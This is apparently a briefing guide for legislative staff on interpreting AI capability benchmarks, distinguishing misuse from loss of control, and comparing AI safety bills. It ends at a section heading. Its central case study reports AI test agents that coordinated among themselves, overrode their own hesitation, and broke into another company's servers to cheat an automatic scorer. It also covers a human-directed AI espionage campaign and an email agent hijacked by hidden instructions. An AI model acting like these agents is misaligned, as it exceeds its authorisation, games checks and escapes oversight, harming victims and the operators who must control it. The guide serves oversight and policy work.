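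A later stage of training, reinforcement learning, adds to the unevenness. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring system grades each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make successful approaches more likely. This works best when a computer can do the grading. Computers can test software and check the answers to many mathematical problems, so developers can run huge numbers of attempts without paying anyone to grade them. The method works less well for tasks like writing a chicken recipe, because a computer cannot taste the result.

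In her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, gives the example of arranging children's summer camps. A parent has to weigh dates, reviews and where the children's friends are going, which takes no great intellect but is hard to score. Business strategy is also hard to score, and its results may take years to appear.

Toner adds three causes that have less to do with training. The first is how easily the model can be given the information it needs. A programmer can paste in a whole program, but a colleague of Toner's who manages research grants relies on several awkward websites, guidance that is partly out of date, and knowing whom to phone. Much of the work in a legislator's office also depends on scattered information of this kind. The second is whether anyone is trying to trick the model. A scientist analysing her own data can rely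 on AI more than an army can. The third is whether the task involves physical work, which remains difficult for AI. Robots can already mix and test some new materials, but Toner's husband, a chemist, uses equipment with a takeaway box taped to part of it, which he built himself.

Anthropic's Project Vend combined several of these difficulties. The company put its model Claude in charge of a small office shop, where it chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. Toner was impressed that it worked at all. But Claude did not accept an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, invented an address for payments, and sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up their price.

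### Half a day's work, or half an hour's

The same model can also get opposite headlines when people report different points on the same measurement. METR, the group that tests models for dangerous abilities, publishes a widely quoted figure called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes the method. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then give the same tasks to an AI agent. The agent usually fails more often on longer tasks, so the researchers fit a curve to the results and find the task length at which the curve predicts 50% success. METR tracks the results on a page called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which also gives the length for 80% success.

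On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. An enthusiast could report that AI does half a day's work, and a sceptic that it manages half an hour's, from the same curve. METR's curve has roughly this form:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The two published figures imply a b of about 0.58. At that value, the model would succeed on about 71% of one-hour tasks and a third of 16-hour tasks, and its horizon at 90% success would be only about seven minutes. An office that can check every answer may accept 50% success, but one that cannot would want to know the horizon at 99%. The curve puts that at a few seconds, but it is too speculative to use at that level.

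The estimate was also very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% figure ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks, which raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11%, to about 5 hours 20 minutes. Two months later, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. These revisions happened without any change to the model itself, so a legislator has good reason to ignore a claim that one model is 10% ahead of another.

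The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as driving and operating a computer. In a later note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reported that horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons for computer tasks that depend on reading the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours would fall to between three and eight minutes. METR put a related model's horizon for making a cup of coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

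The figures have since grown quickly. METR's newest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Anyone who quotes the one-week figure should first find out what success rate it refers to.

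### Two scores on the same day

The software around a model can change a score as much as the choice of success rate does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026.

The foundation got the lower score using a standard set-up that is the same for every company's model. It got the higher score by allowing features that OpenAI had designed to manage which text the model has available as it works. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long puzzle some earlier moves have to be shortened or dropped. Software that handles this well can keep a model from losing track of the puzzle.

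A staffer comparing Astra with a rival should use the 62.7% score, because both were tested with the same set-up. The 99.9% score better shows what Astra can do with good supporting software. It is also more relevant to questions about danger, because a capable attacker will not keep to the standard set-up.

### What the weak spots imply

People who disagree about what AI's uneven abilities imply mostly accept that the unevenness exists. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI's effects to arrive slowly, both worked on the *International AI Safety Report*, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a writer. Toner was one of its informal reviewers. They disagree about causes and forecasts, as the experts in the podcast study did.

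Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) divides technological change into three stages, according to a summary on Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship. The stages are inventing something, turning it into useful products, and getting people to adopt it widely. For example, a better language model is an invention and a legal research tool built on it is a product, but law firms still have to be persuaded to change how they work. Most AI progress so far has been in the first stage. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answers common misreadings of the essay and compares it with AI 2027, a scenario in which AI advances much faster.

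AI's weak spots slow the later stages because a job involves many tasks. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan notes that AI can pass the bar exam, but that lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he also says that AI tools for writing research reports have proved more useful than agents that shop online, partly because a poor report does less harm than a wrong purchase.

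The best evidence for this view comes from a study he and Kapoor wrote with colleagues at Princeton, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They tested 15 models released over about two years, up to mid-2026. They gave agents each task five times, reworded the instructions, and made some of the agents' tools fail on purpose. Accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and many handled a broken tool better than a reworded request, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

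Reliability improved moderately on 26 simulated customer-service tasks and hardly at all on 165 tasks for a general assistant. These are only two tests, and the researchers ran each with a single software set-up. The ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that the choice of set-up could make a large difference. Some aspects of reliability did improve, as newer models broke the rules less often and estimated their own accuracy more realistically.

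Other people expect the gaps to close. One argument is that AI systems will soon do AI research and repair their own weaknesses. In May 2025, *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (Toner, 2025) cited Google's use of its Gemini model to make model training 1% faster. By November 2026 there was stronger evidence. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

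That estimate is imprecise, since the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. The finding therefore shows rapid progress where AI is already strong, but gives little evidence about whether AI is improving where it is weak.

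For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing tests is part of AI research, so the failed designs are evidence against the idea that AI can already fix its own weaknesses.

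Company records support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that test results greatly exaggerate what AI does in messy, everyday work. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than projected from METR's chart. These records are also biased, because staff choose which tasks to give the AI, but they are more relevant than test results to a legislator's question about jobs.

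Even if AI improves slowly on average, it could still improve suddenly at some tasks. Mollick (2025), one of the researchers behind the consultants' experiment, argues in *The Shape of AI* that a single weak step can hold up a whole process, and that fixing it can make many tasks possible at once. For example, an agent that writes perfect reports is no use until it can log in to the office system.

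### When a few strengths are enough

Toner expects AI to stay uneven for a long time but still thinks it could be very disruptive. Coey (2026) observes in *On Jaggedness* that some people judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst. The appropriate standard depends on the use. A company that wants to replace an employee has to care about the tasks AI does worst, whereas an attacker can choose the ones it does best. The members at the House roundtable could therefore reasonably worry about Mythos's hacking skills without knowing whether it could run a shop.

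Unreliability also matters less to some attackers than to legitimate users. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time, and each attempt is independent. It would succeed five times in a row only about 33% of the time, which is far too low for a bank that wants to automate payments. But a thief may need only one success, and the agent would succeed at least once in five attempts more than 99.9% of the time.

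The calculation favours the attacker less if the job has many stages. An attack with ten stages, each with an 80% chance of success, would work about one time in nine unless the attacker could retry failed stages. A failed attempt may also alert the defenders, so Narayanan's point about the consequences of errors applies to criminals too. A legislator therefore needs to know how much an attacker would lose by failing.

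Unevenness also makes it risky to rely on good AI systems to defend against bad ones, as LeCun proposes. Toner points out that defensive uses could be among the areas that lag. She concludes that people should push hard now on AI for cyber defence and protection against biological threats, rather than wait for general progress to deliver it.

On the evidence so far, AI's uneven performance is a good reason to doubt that it will replace whole professions as fast as test scores suggest, but it doesn't justify dismissing a warning about one particular ability. A briefer can also tell a legislator which results over the next year or two would strengthen each side.

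| What to watch | Would suggest that weak spots slow AI down | Would suggest that the gaps close, or matter less |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks that need judgement | Models stay below people while horizons on checkable tasks keep doubling | Models catch up soon after they improve on checkable tasks |
| Repeated runs of one task | Consistency stays flat as accuracy rises | Agents succeed nearly every time, however a user words the request |
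| Companies' records of real work | Task lengths keep falling behind the test results | Task lengths catch up with the test results |
| Cyber attacks | Attackers still need experts for the stages where AI fails | Unskilled people complete whole attacks with AI |

### Rewriting "PhD level"

Broad claims about how capable AI is usually start as narrower, more accurate ones. AAP's press release for the *International AI Safety Report*, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, says that leading systems "exceeded PhD-level expert performance on science benchmarks". In speeches, this often becomes "AI is now at PhD level". Asking four questions can turn the slogan back into a claim that someone can check.

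| Question | The sentence after answering it |
|---|---|
| Which task? | AI models can answer graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. |
| What success rate? | The best AI models correctly answer more than 80% of a set of graduate-level science questions. |
| Under what conditions? | In a multiple-choice test, the best AI models of 2025 correctly answered more than 80% of a set of graduate-level science questions. |
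| Compared with whom? | In a multiple-choice test, the best AI models of 2025 correctly answered more than 80% of a set of graduate-level science questions, while specialists with a doctorate in the field, or studying for one, got about 65% on a larger set of similar questions. |

The test is GPQA, whose creators wrote the questions so that a web search would not reveal the answers. The 80% comes from Bengio and colleagues, and the 65% from the creators' own trial in 2023. The comparison is rough because the models and the specialists did not answer exactly the same set of questions. A careful staffer would also ask whether the questions were in the models' training text, since a model can score well by memorising answers.

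Few legislators will repeat the final sentence aloud, but a shorter version keeps most of its meaning: "The best AI models beat specialists on a multiple-choice science test, but earning a doctorate takes more than passing such a test."

### Common errors

Labels such as "PhD level" reduce a model's uneven abilities to a single level. Toner criticises a well-known chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which labels successive models as a preschooler, an elementary-school pupil and a smart high-school student. Models that answered about half of the GPQA questions correctly could not reliably tell whether two lines crossed once or twice. No schoolchild has that combination of abilities, so a school-level label predicts neither result.

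The opposite error is to treat one failure as proof that AI is weak in general. Melanie Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, describes a problem that asks for the total when a man picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of them rather small. The size is irrelevant and the answer is 190, but researchers at Apple found in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse when they added such details. In the same year, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The kiwi result is a good reason to check an AI system's arithmetic on a messy budget, but it doesn't show that the system cannot do mathematics.

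When testers fail to get a model to do something dangerous, that is also weak evidence that the model is safe. Bengio and colleagues warn that results depend so heavily on the examples and wording used that testers can rarely prove a model incapable of something dangerous. "The testers could not get it to do this" is more accurate than "it cannot do this", and a legislator who hears the first version can ask how hard the testers tried.

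A time horizon of five hours refers to how long a person would need to do a task, though people often misread it as how long an AI agent can work alone. The agent may finish much sooner. The figure also doesn't mean that the agent can do every five-hour task, since METR's tasks are mostly software problems with a clear finish.

Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster than most policy documents. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* said most experts agreed that AI could not independently complete projects lasting several days. Nine months later, METR reported that AI had succeeded on test tasks that take people about a week. The tests are tidier than real projects, so the experts may still be partly right, but a briefing that repeats the February claim without its date will mislead readers. The staffer with the chicken recipes should likewise try a current model on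 a task from the office before deciding what AI can do.

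## Explaining whether the danger comes from AI agents or from people

A legislator who accepts that AI is good at breaking into computers will next want to know who would carry out the attacks. If the answer is criminals and foreign spies, the natural response is to keep the most capable models away from them, but that would not stop an AI agent from attacking a company without being told to. Witnesses often switch between these two dangers within a single answer, and a staffer who misses the switch may help draft a bill that addresses only one of the member's concerns.

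### Misuse, accident and loss of control

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) classifies misuse, such as fraud, manipulation, cyber attacks and help with biological or chemical weapons, as "malicious use". It treats loss of control as a kind of malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. It also covers systemic risks, such as the effects of AI on jobs, which can occur even if every system works properly and every user is honest.

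Misuse differs from malfunction in what the user intended. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described malfunctions as causing serious risks even when users intend no harm.

"Accident" is the everyday word for harm that nobody intended. It can overlap with loss of control, which means that people cannot stop what an agent is doing. If an agent misreads a request and deletes a company's customer records, that is an accident, but it is not a loss of control if the user can switch the agent off at once. A criminal who releases an agent with orders to copy itself, then finds he cannot recall it, is responsible for both misuse and a loss of control.

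Cyber attacks fit these categories badly. The safety report discusses them under malicious use, which made sense when a person intended every attack. But in July 2026, AI agents broke into a company's systems without anyone asking them to.

### Who set the goal, who chose the steps, who could have stopped it

A briefer can ask who set the goal, who chose the steps and who could have stopped what happened, instead of asking a legislator to choose a category. The answers are often different parties, as in these invented cases.

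| Case | Who set the goal | Who chose the steps | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster uses a chatbot to write fake emails from a bank | The fraudster | The fraudster | The chatbot's maker, the email provider or the bank |
| An office tells an agent to free up storage, and it deletes the payroll | The office | The agent | The office, by not letting the agent delete files |
| An agent sorting a user's email obeys an instruction that a stranger hid in a message, and sends out private files | The user, then the stranger | The agent | The agent's maker or the user |
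| A gang orders an agent to rob one online shop, and it goes on to rob others | The gang, for the first shop only | The agent | The gang, if it can still reach the agent |

The fraudster's case is misuse and the payroll case is an accident. The hijacked email agent and the gang's agent are harder to classify, because a person with bad intentions started something that an AI system carried further. Arguing about the label would waste meeting time, since the answers in each row already show where a law could intervene. Criminal law and access limits apply to whoever set the goal, testing and design rules affect how an agent chooses its steps, and monitoring duties fall on whoever could have stopped it.

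### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI safety, investigated independently at OpenAI's offices for six days and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

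People at OpenAI set the original goal. They were running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software, and had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. They instructed each agent to attack one test program using one specified weakness, so the agents were told to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. Many of the tasks were also impossible, which the test's creators had not intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident came from those 198.

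The agents chose the steps. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that the agents could cheat. The agents also gave one another goals, and one assigned work to hundreds of others. In an exchange OpenAI published, an agent held back because the action was unauthorised, then went ahead after another wrote "GO". Other agents refused to take part.

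As a result, agents ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report, released the same day as its public account. The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. OpenAI was not using the check they were trying to fool, so many of them already had an answer that would have passed.

Several people could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet without permission. An alarm on 27 June led staff to the test, but those on call advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI paused some tests in early July after the agents' activity caused an outage, then restarted them on 7 July. The main break-in began on 11 July. Many of the agents stopped running the next day, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face locked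 out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, after Hugging Face had dealt with the attack.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was behind it. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

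### Three ways to read the incident

People have drawn at least three lessons from these events, and a legislator may hear any of them presented as the whole story.

Some people see the incident as agents acting outside their instructions. OpenAI itself wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". Early news coverage made this sound more innocent than it was. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A month later, the investigators published extracts from the agents' written reasoning, in which agents described the attack as outside their task, and sometimes as unethical, but joined anyway. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it, so the fault was not limited to one agent. The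 evidence doesn't suggest that the agents were hostile to people, though. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, wrote that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

Others blame OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses the alarms that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI's own evidence supports this view. OpenAI had not applied the protections that its customers' systems have. When it later repeated the test with the ordinary ChatGPT set-up, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. It also found that its existing monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, had it been running. OpenAI ran these checks itself after the breach, and the outside investigation did not cover its safeguards. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) files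 the case with other incidents under "accidental cyberattacks".

The incident also shows what a hostile user could do. OpenAI warned that people may use such abilities deliberately once comparable models are widely available. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) estimates that models anyone can download are three to 12 months behind the best private ones. If that holds for hacking, models like those in the July test could be free to download by the summer of 2027, and their users could remove any safeguards. The attack needed a lot of computing power, though. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days, and while a government could pay for that, few criminals could.

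All three readings can be true at once. If a bull breaks through a fence its owner knew was weak, the bull did the damage, the owner is still responsible, and a thief may notice how easily the fence gave way. Senator Josh Hawley combined two of the readings in a letter to OpenAI. The letter mentioned "AI models going rogue" and called the company's conduct "reckless", according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026).

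People mainly disagree about whether better barriers will be enough as the agents improve. Someone who shares LeCun's view that engineers can gradually make AI safe will point to the hundredfold reduction, while someone who shares Yampolskiy's doubts will reply that OpenAI had tested this barrier and believed it would hold. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, takes the more worried view. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she called the incident "a major warning shot" and made clear that this was her own opinion.

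Whether the July incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions, and OpenAI could not stop them until it noticed them. It began to contain them within about a day of the alarm on 19 July. People who reserve the term for cases where nobody can regain control would call this a near miss at most. OpenAI treats it as evidence that loss-of-control incidents are now possible. A briefer can avoid the argument by saying, "OpenAI's test agents broke into another company without orders, and OpenAI took eight days to notice."

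A briefer should mention the limits of the independent investigation. It covered only seven questions, which the investigators agreed with OpenAI, and a range of dates that OpenAI chose. OpenAI could remove from the published report anything that was not already public. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They had too much text to read themselves, so they used AI agents to analyse most of it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators warned that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that some of its analysis was deliberately misleading.

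### The espionage campaign of 2025

In an earlier case, people clearly set the goal. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September that year. Anthropic believed the group behind it had Chinese state backing. The group used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations around the world and succeeded in a few cases.

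People picked the targets. Anthropic claimed that Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work, with human operators making perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Anthropic eventually stopped the campaign by closing the accounts.

Security specialists questioned how autonomous the operation had been. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that critics thought Anthropic had played down the human role, and that some suspected a marketing exercise. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* and Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* describe similar doubts. Outsiders could not check the percentage because only Anthropic, which sells the model, had the full records. The company's full report, also titled *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage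 campaign*, is more careful than the headlines and describes autonomous operations "with human supervision".

Even an accurate figure for Claude's share of the work would be weak evidence of who was in charge. Choosing a target may be 1% of the work, but it determines who gets hurt. Claude's share is better evidence of how much labour an attack takes. If Claude did most of the work, a small group could attack 30 organisations at once, which used to take a large team. The critics and Anthropic therefore disagree about how soon less skilled attackers will be able to run such campaigns, not about who was to blame.

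The two cases are useful for a legislator to compare. Both ended with intruders inside other organisations' computers. In 2025, hostile people directed an AI system that largely did as they asked, whereas in 2026 people with no hostile purpose ran AI systems that did something they had not asked for.

### From cause to remedy

American criminal law usually depends on what a person intended. The main federal law against hacking applies to people who gain access to a computer knowingly or intentionally. It clearly covers the operators of the 2025 campaign, although they are unlikely ever to appear in an American court. It fits the July 2026 break-in poorly, because the agents are not people and nobody at OpenAI intended it. Hugging Face might still have a civil claim for negligence if it could show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. A legislator who wants the law to cover harm that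 nobody intended therefore has to impose duties on companies rather than create new crimes.

| Cause | Remedies that address it | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A person uses AI to do harm | Limits on who can use the most capable models; screening of users and of orders for dangerous materials; prosecution | Agents that do harm inside the company that built them |
| An AI agent acts outside its instructions | Secure test environments; monitoring; tests of how models behave; power to shut a system down | People who run a downloaded model on their own computers |
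| Either, or nobody knows yet | Outside audits; compulsory incident reports; independent investigations | Harm that happens before anyone has read the report |

The *Singapore Consensus*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also treats these causes as separate areas of policy. For biological weapons, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA. For loss of control, they want tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. They list monitoring groups of agents under cyber misuse, as a way to catch coordinated criminal campaigns, but the July incident shows that agents can coordinate an attack without any criminal involved. They also note that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them.

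Members of a divided legislature can support audits and incident reports without agreeing on which danger is greater. These measures also help when the cause of an incident is unknown. For five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, the public did not know whether a criminal, a government or a company's own test was responsible. METR has since argued for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants outsiders to establish which models and safeguards were involved, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the root cause. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, so METR suggests starting with a narrower one to establish the basic facts.

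The power to shut down AI agents is less useful than it sounds unless somebody is also watching them. OpenAI could have switched off its own agents at any time in July, but it didn't because the people with that power had not understood what was happening.

### What the laws and bills cover

A bill's definition of the danger determines which of these cases it covers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models and defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping the control of its developer or user; or carrying out a cyber attack or a serious crime such as murder or theft with "no meaningful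 human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

Spies could repeat the 2025 campaign and cause $2 billion in damage, and under that last condition the attack might still fall outside the definition if people had meaningfully supervised the model. The experts' dispute about how autonomous Claude had been would then become a dispute about whether the law applied.

The July incident raises a different difficulty because the damage was far below the threshold. SB 53 also requires companies to report certain incidents to the state, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the July incident qualifies, because the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer. A briefer can test any draft by asking whether it would have applied to the espionage campaign and to the Hugging Face incident.

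New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law closely. The act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. The most closely watched Senate effort is a bill that Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, negotiated with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. LaCasse reports that the talks began largely because a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that self-improving AI could lead to human extinction, a loss-of-control risk. Yet Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, describes the bill as aimed at nuclear or biological threats "enabled by AI", which suggests misuse by people.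 Developers would have to work with government experts to test their models, and the testing could catch either problem, depending on what the experts look for.

Other reports suggest that the Senate draft was broader. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) describes a requirement for companies to show that they are taking reasonable precautions. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) also reports a power to block unsafe models and a clause overriding state AI laws. A duty to take precautions would suit the July incident because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. The override clause makes the definition even more important, because a federal law that covered only weapons could create a gap if it replaced state laws that also cover loss of control.

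Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants federal law to require a "kill switch", a way to shut down an AI system that behaves dangerously. Ro Khanna, another California Democrat in the House, supports the idea, and President Trump has spoken in favour of it. A kill switch is mainly a remedy for loss of control. It would also let a company cut off a criminal who uses its servers, but it could not shut down a model that the criminal had downloaded.

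The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is at the far end of the range. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill defines superintelligence partly by whether a system could surpass people in most mental fields or take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Because the definition is based on ability, it applies whether a person or the system itself would set the goal. The bill would also pause development of models above a computing-power threshold until a new federal department had written safety rules.

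Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that covers harm caused by people and by AI agents. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to order the block. Neither the 2025 campaign nor the July incident came close to those figures, so the draft's rules on audits and incident reports are likely to matter more often than the government's power to block a model. Legislators should also know that Anthropic would have to obey the law it is proposing.

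| Measure | Misuse by people | Agents acting without orders | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Weapons; cyber attacks only if unsupervised | Yes, above a high threshold of harm | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's | Close to California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| House "kill switch" proposal | Only on systems the company can still reach | Yes, if someone notices in time | Not law |
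| Klobuchar's Senate bill | Nuclear and biological threats | Possibly, through a duty to take precautions | Not law; talks stalled in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Indirectly, by stopping development | Yes | In committee in both chambers |
| Anthropic's draft | Biological weapons and cyber attacks | Yes, if a model escapes control | Private draft, sent to members |

The federal entries may soon be out of date. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported in late September that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election. Democrats won control of Congress in that election. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that they will have a new opportunity to legislate in 2027, although Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry.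 Cruz has said he hopes the parties can agree next year on "addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Bills that Congress has not passed by the time new members take their seats on 3 January will lapse and must be reintroduced.

### Whether to lead with misuse

Many briefers start with misuse, for good reasons. Legislators have dealt with criminals, terrorists and foreign spies throughout their careers, and existing laws cover fraud, hacking and weapons. The evidence is also less open to dispute. Bengio and colleagues describe some kinds of misuse, such as fraud and fake sexual images, as well documented, although nobody has good figures for how common they are. Many sceptics stop listening when a briefer makes claims about what an AI system might "want", and explaining misuse doesn't require such claims.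 Cruz and Klobuchar, who disagree about a great deal, were able to work together on nuclear and biological threats.

The main argument against explaining the danger only as misuse is that this leaves out harm nobody intended. OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage in July, so limiting customers' access would have made no difference. A legislator who has heard only about misuse may reasonably conclude that AI is safe in the hands of a respectable American company, and vote for a bill that exempts what such companies do in their own laboratories. That legislator will also misunderstand the experts who warn of extinction, many of whom worry more about systems that nobody can control than about terrorists.

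Leading with misuse can also affect how members think about other countries. If the danger is a foreign spy with a powerful model, it seems sensible to build better models faster and keep them in the country. But if developers cannot control what they build, racing makes the danger worse, and rival governments share an interest in preventing accidents. Both arguments have some force, and a briefer who mentions only one danger takes a side on foreign policy, perhaps without meaning to.

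Until July 2026, a briefer who raised loss of control had to rely largely on forecasts and laboratory experiments, so it made sense to lead with misuse and leave loss of control for a later meeting. That is harder to justify now that there is a documented case with dates, a named victim and two published accounts. The choice of which case to present first can depend on the bill. If the bill is about access to dangerous models, the espionage campaign is the better opening, followed by a sentence explaining that the bill would not have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face. If it is about testing or containment, the break-in should come first. A briefing on audits or incident reports should include both cases, because the strongest argument for such bills is that investigators may not know at the start whether they are dealing with misuse or loss of control.

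## Reporting probabilities and divided expert opinion

Once legislators accept that AI agents or hostile people could do serious harm, they usually ask how likely it is. Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked four AI companies this on 5 October 2026, at what the city called the first hearing of its kind in the world, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026). Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), an AP story, reports that Menin asked each of them to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario".

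At the hearing, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI did not know how large the risk was, and added that it made no difference whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of those levels was acceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best". She concluded that no company in the room could quantify the risk, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had recently resigned from Anthropic, told the same hearing that humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI on the current path.

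Menin and Dwyer both had a point. A council considering costly rules needs some idea of how large the danger is, but one of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration also concluded, like Dwyer, that 1% and 20% call for the same response. Dwyer then said that companies should not train a model without an "extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control. Menin could have learned more by asking what such a case would contain and who outside OpenAI would check it than from a percentage.

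### What a percentage means here

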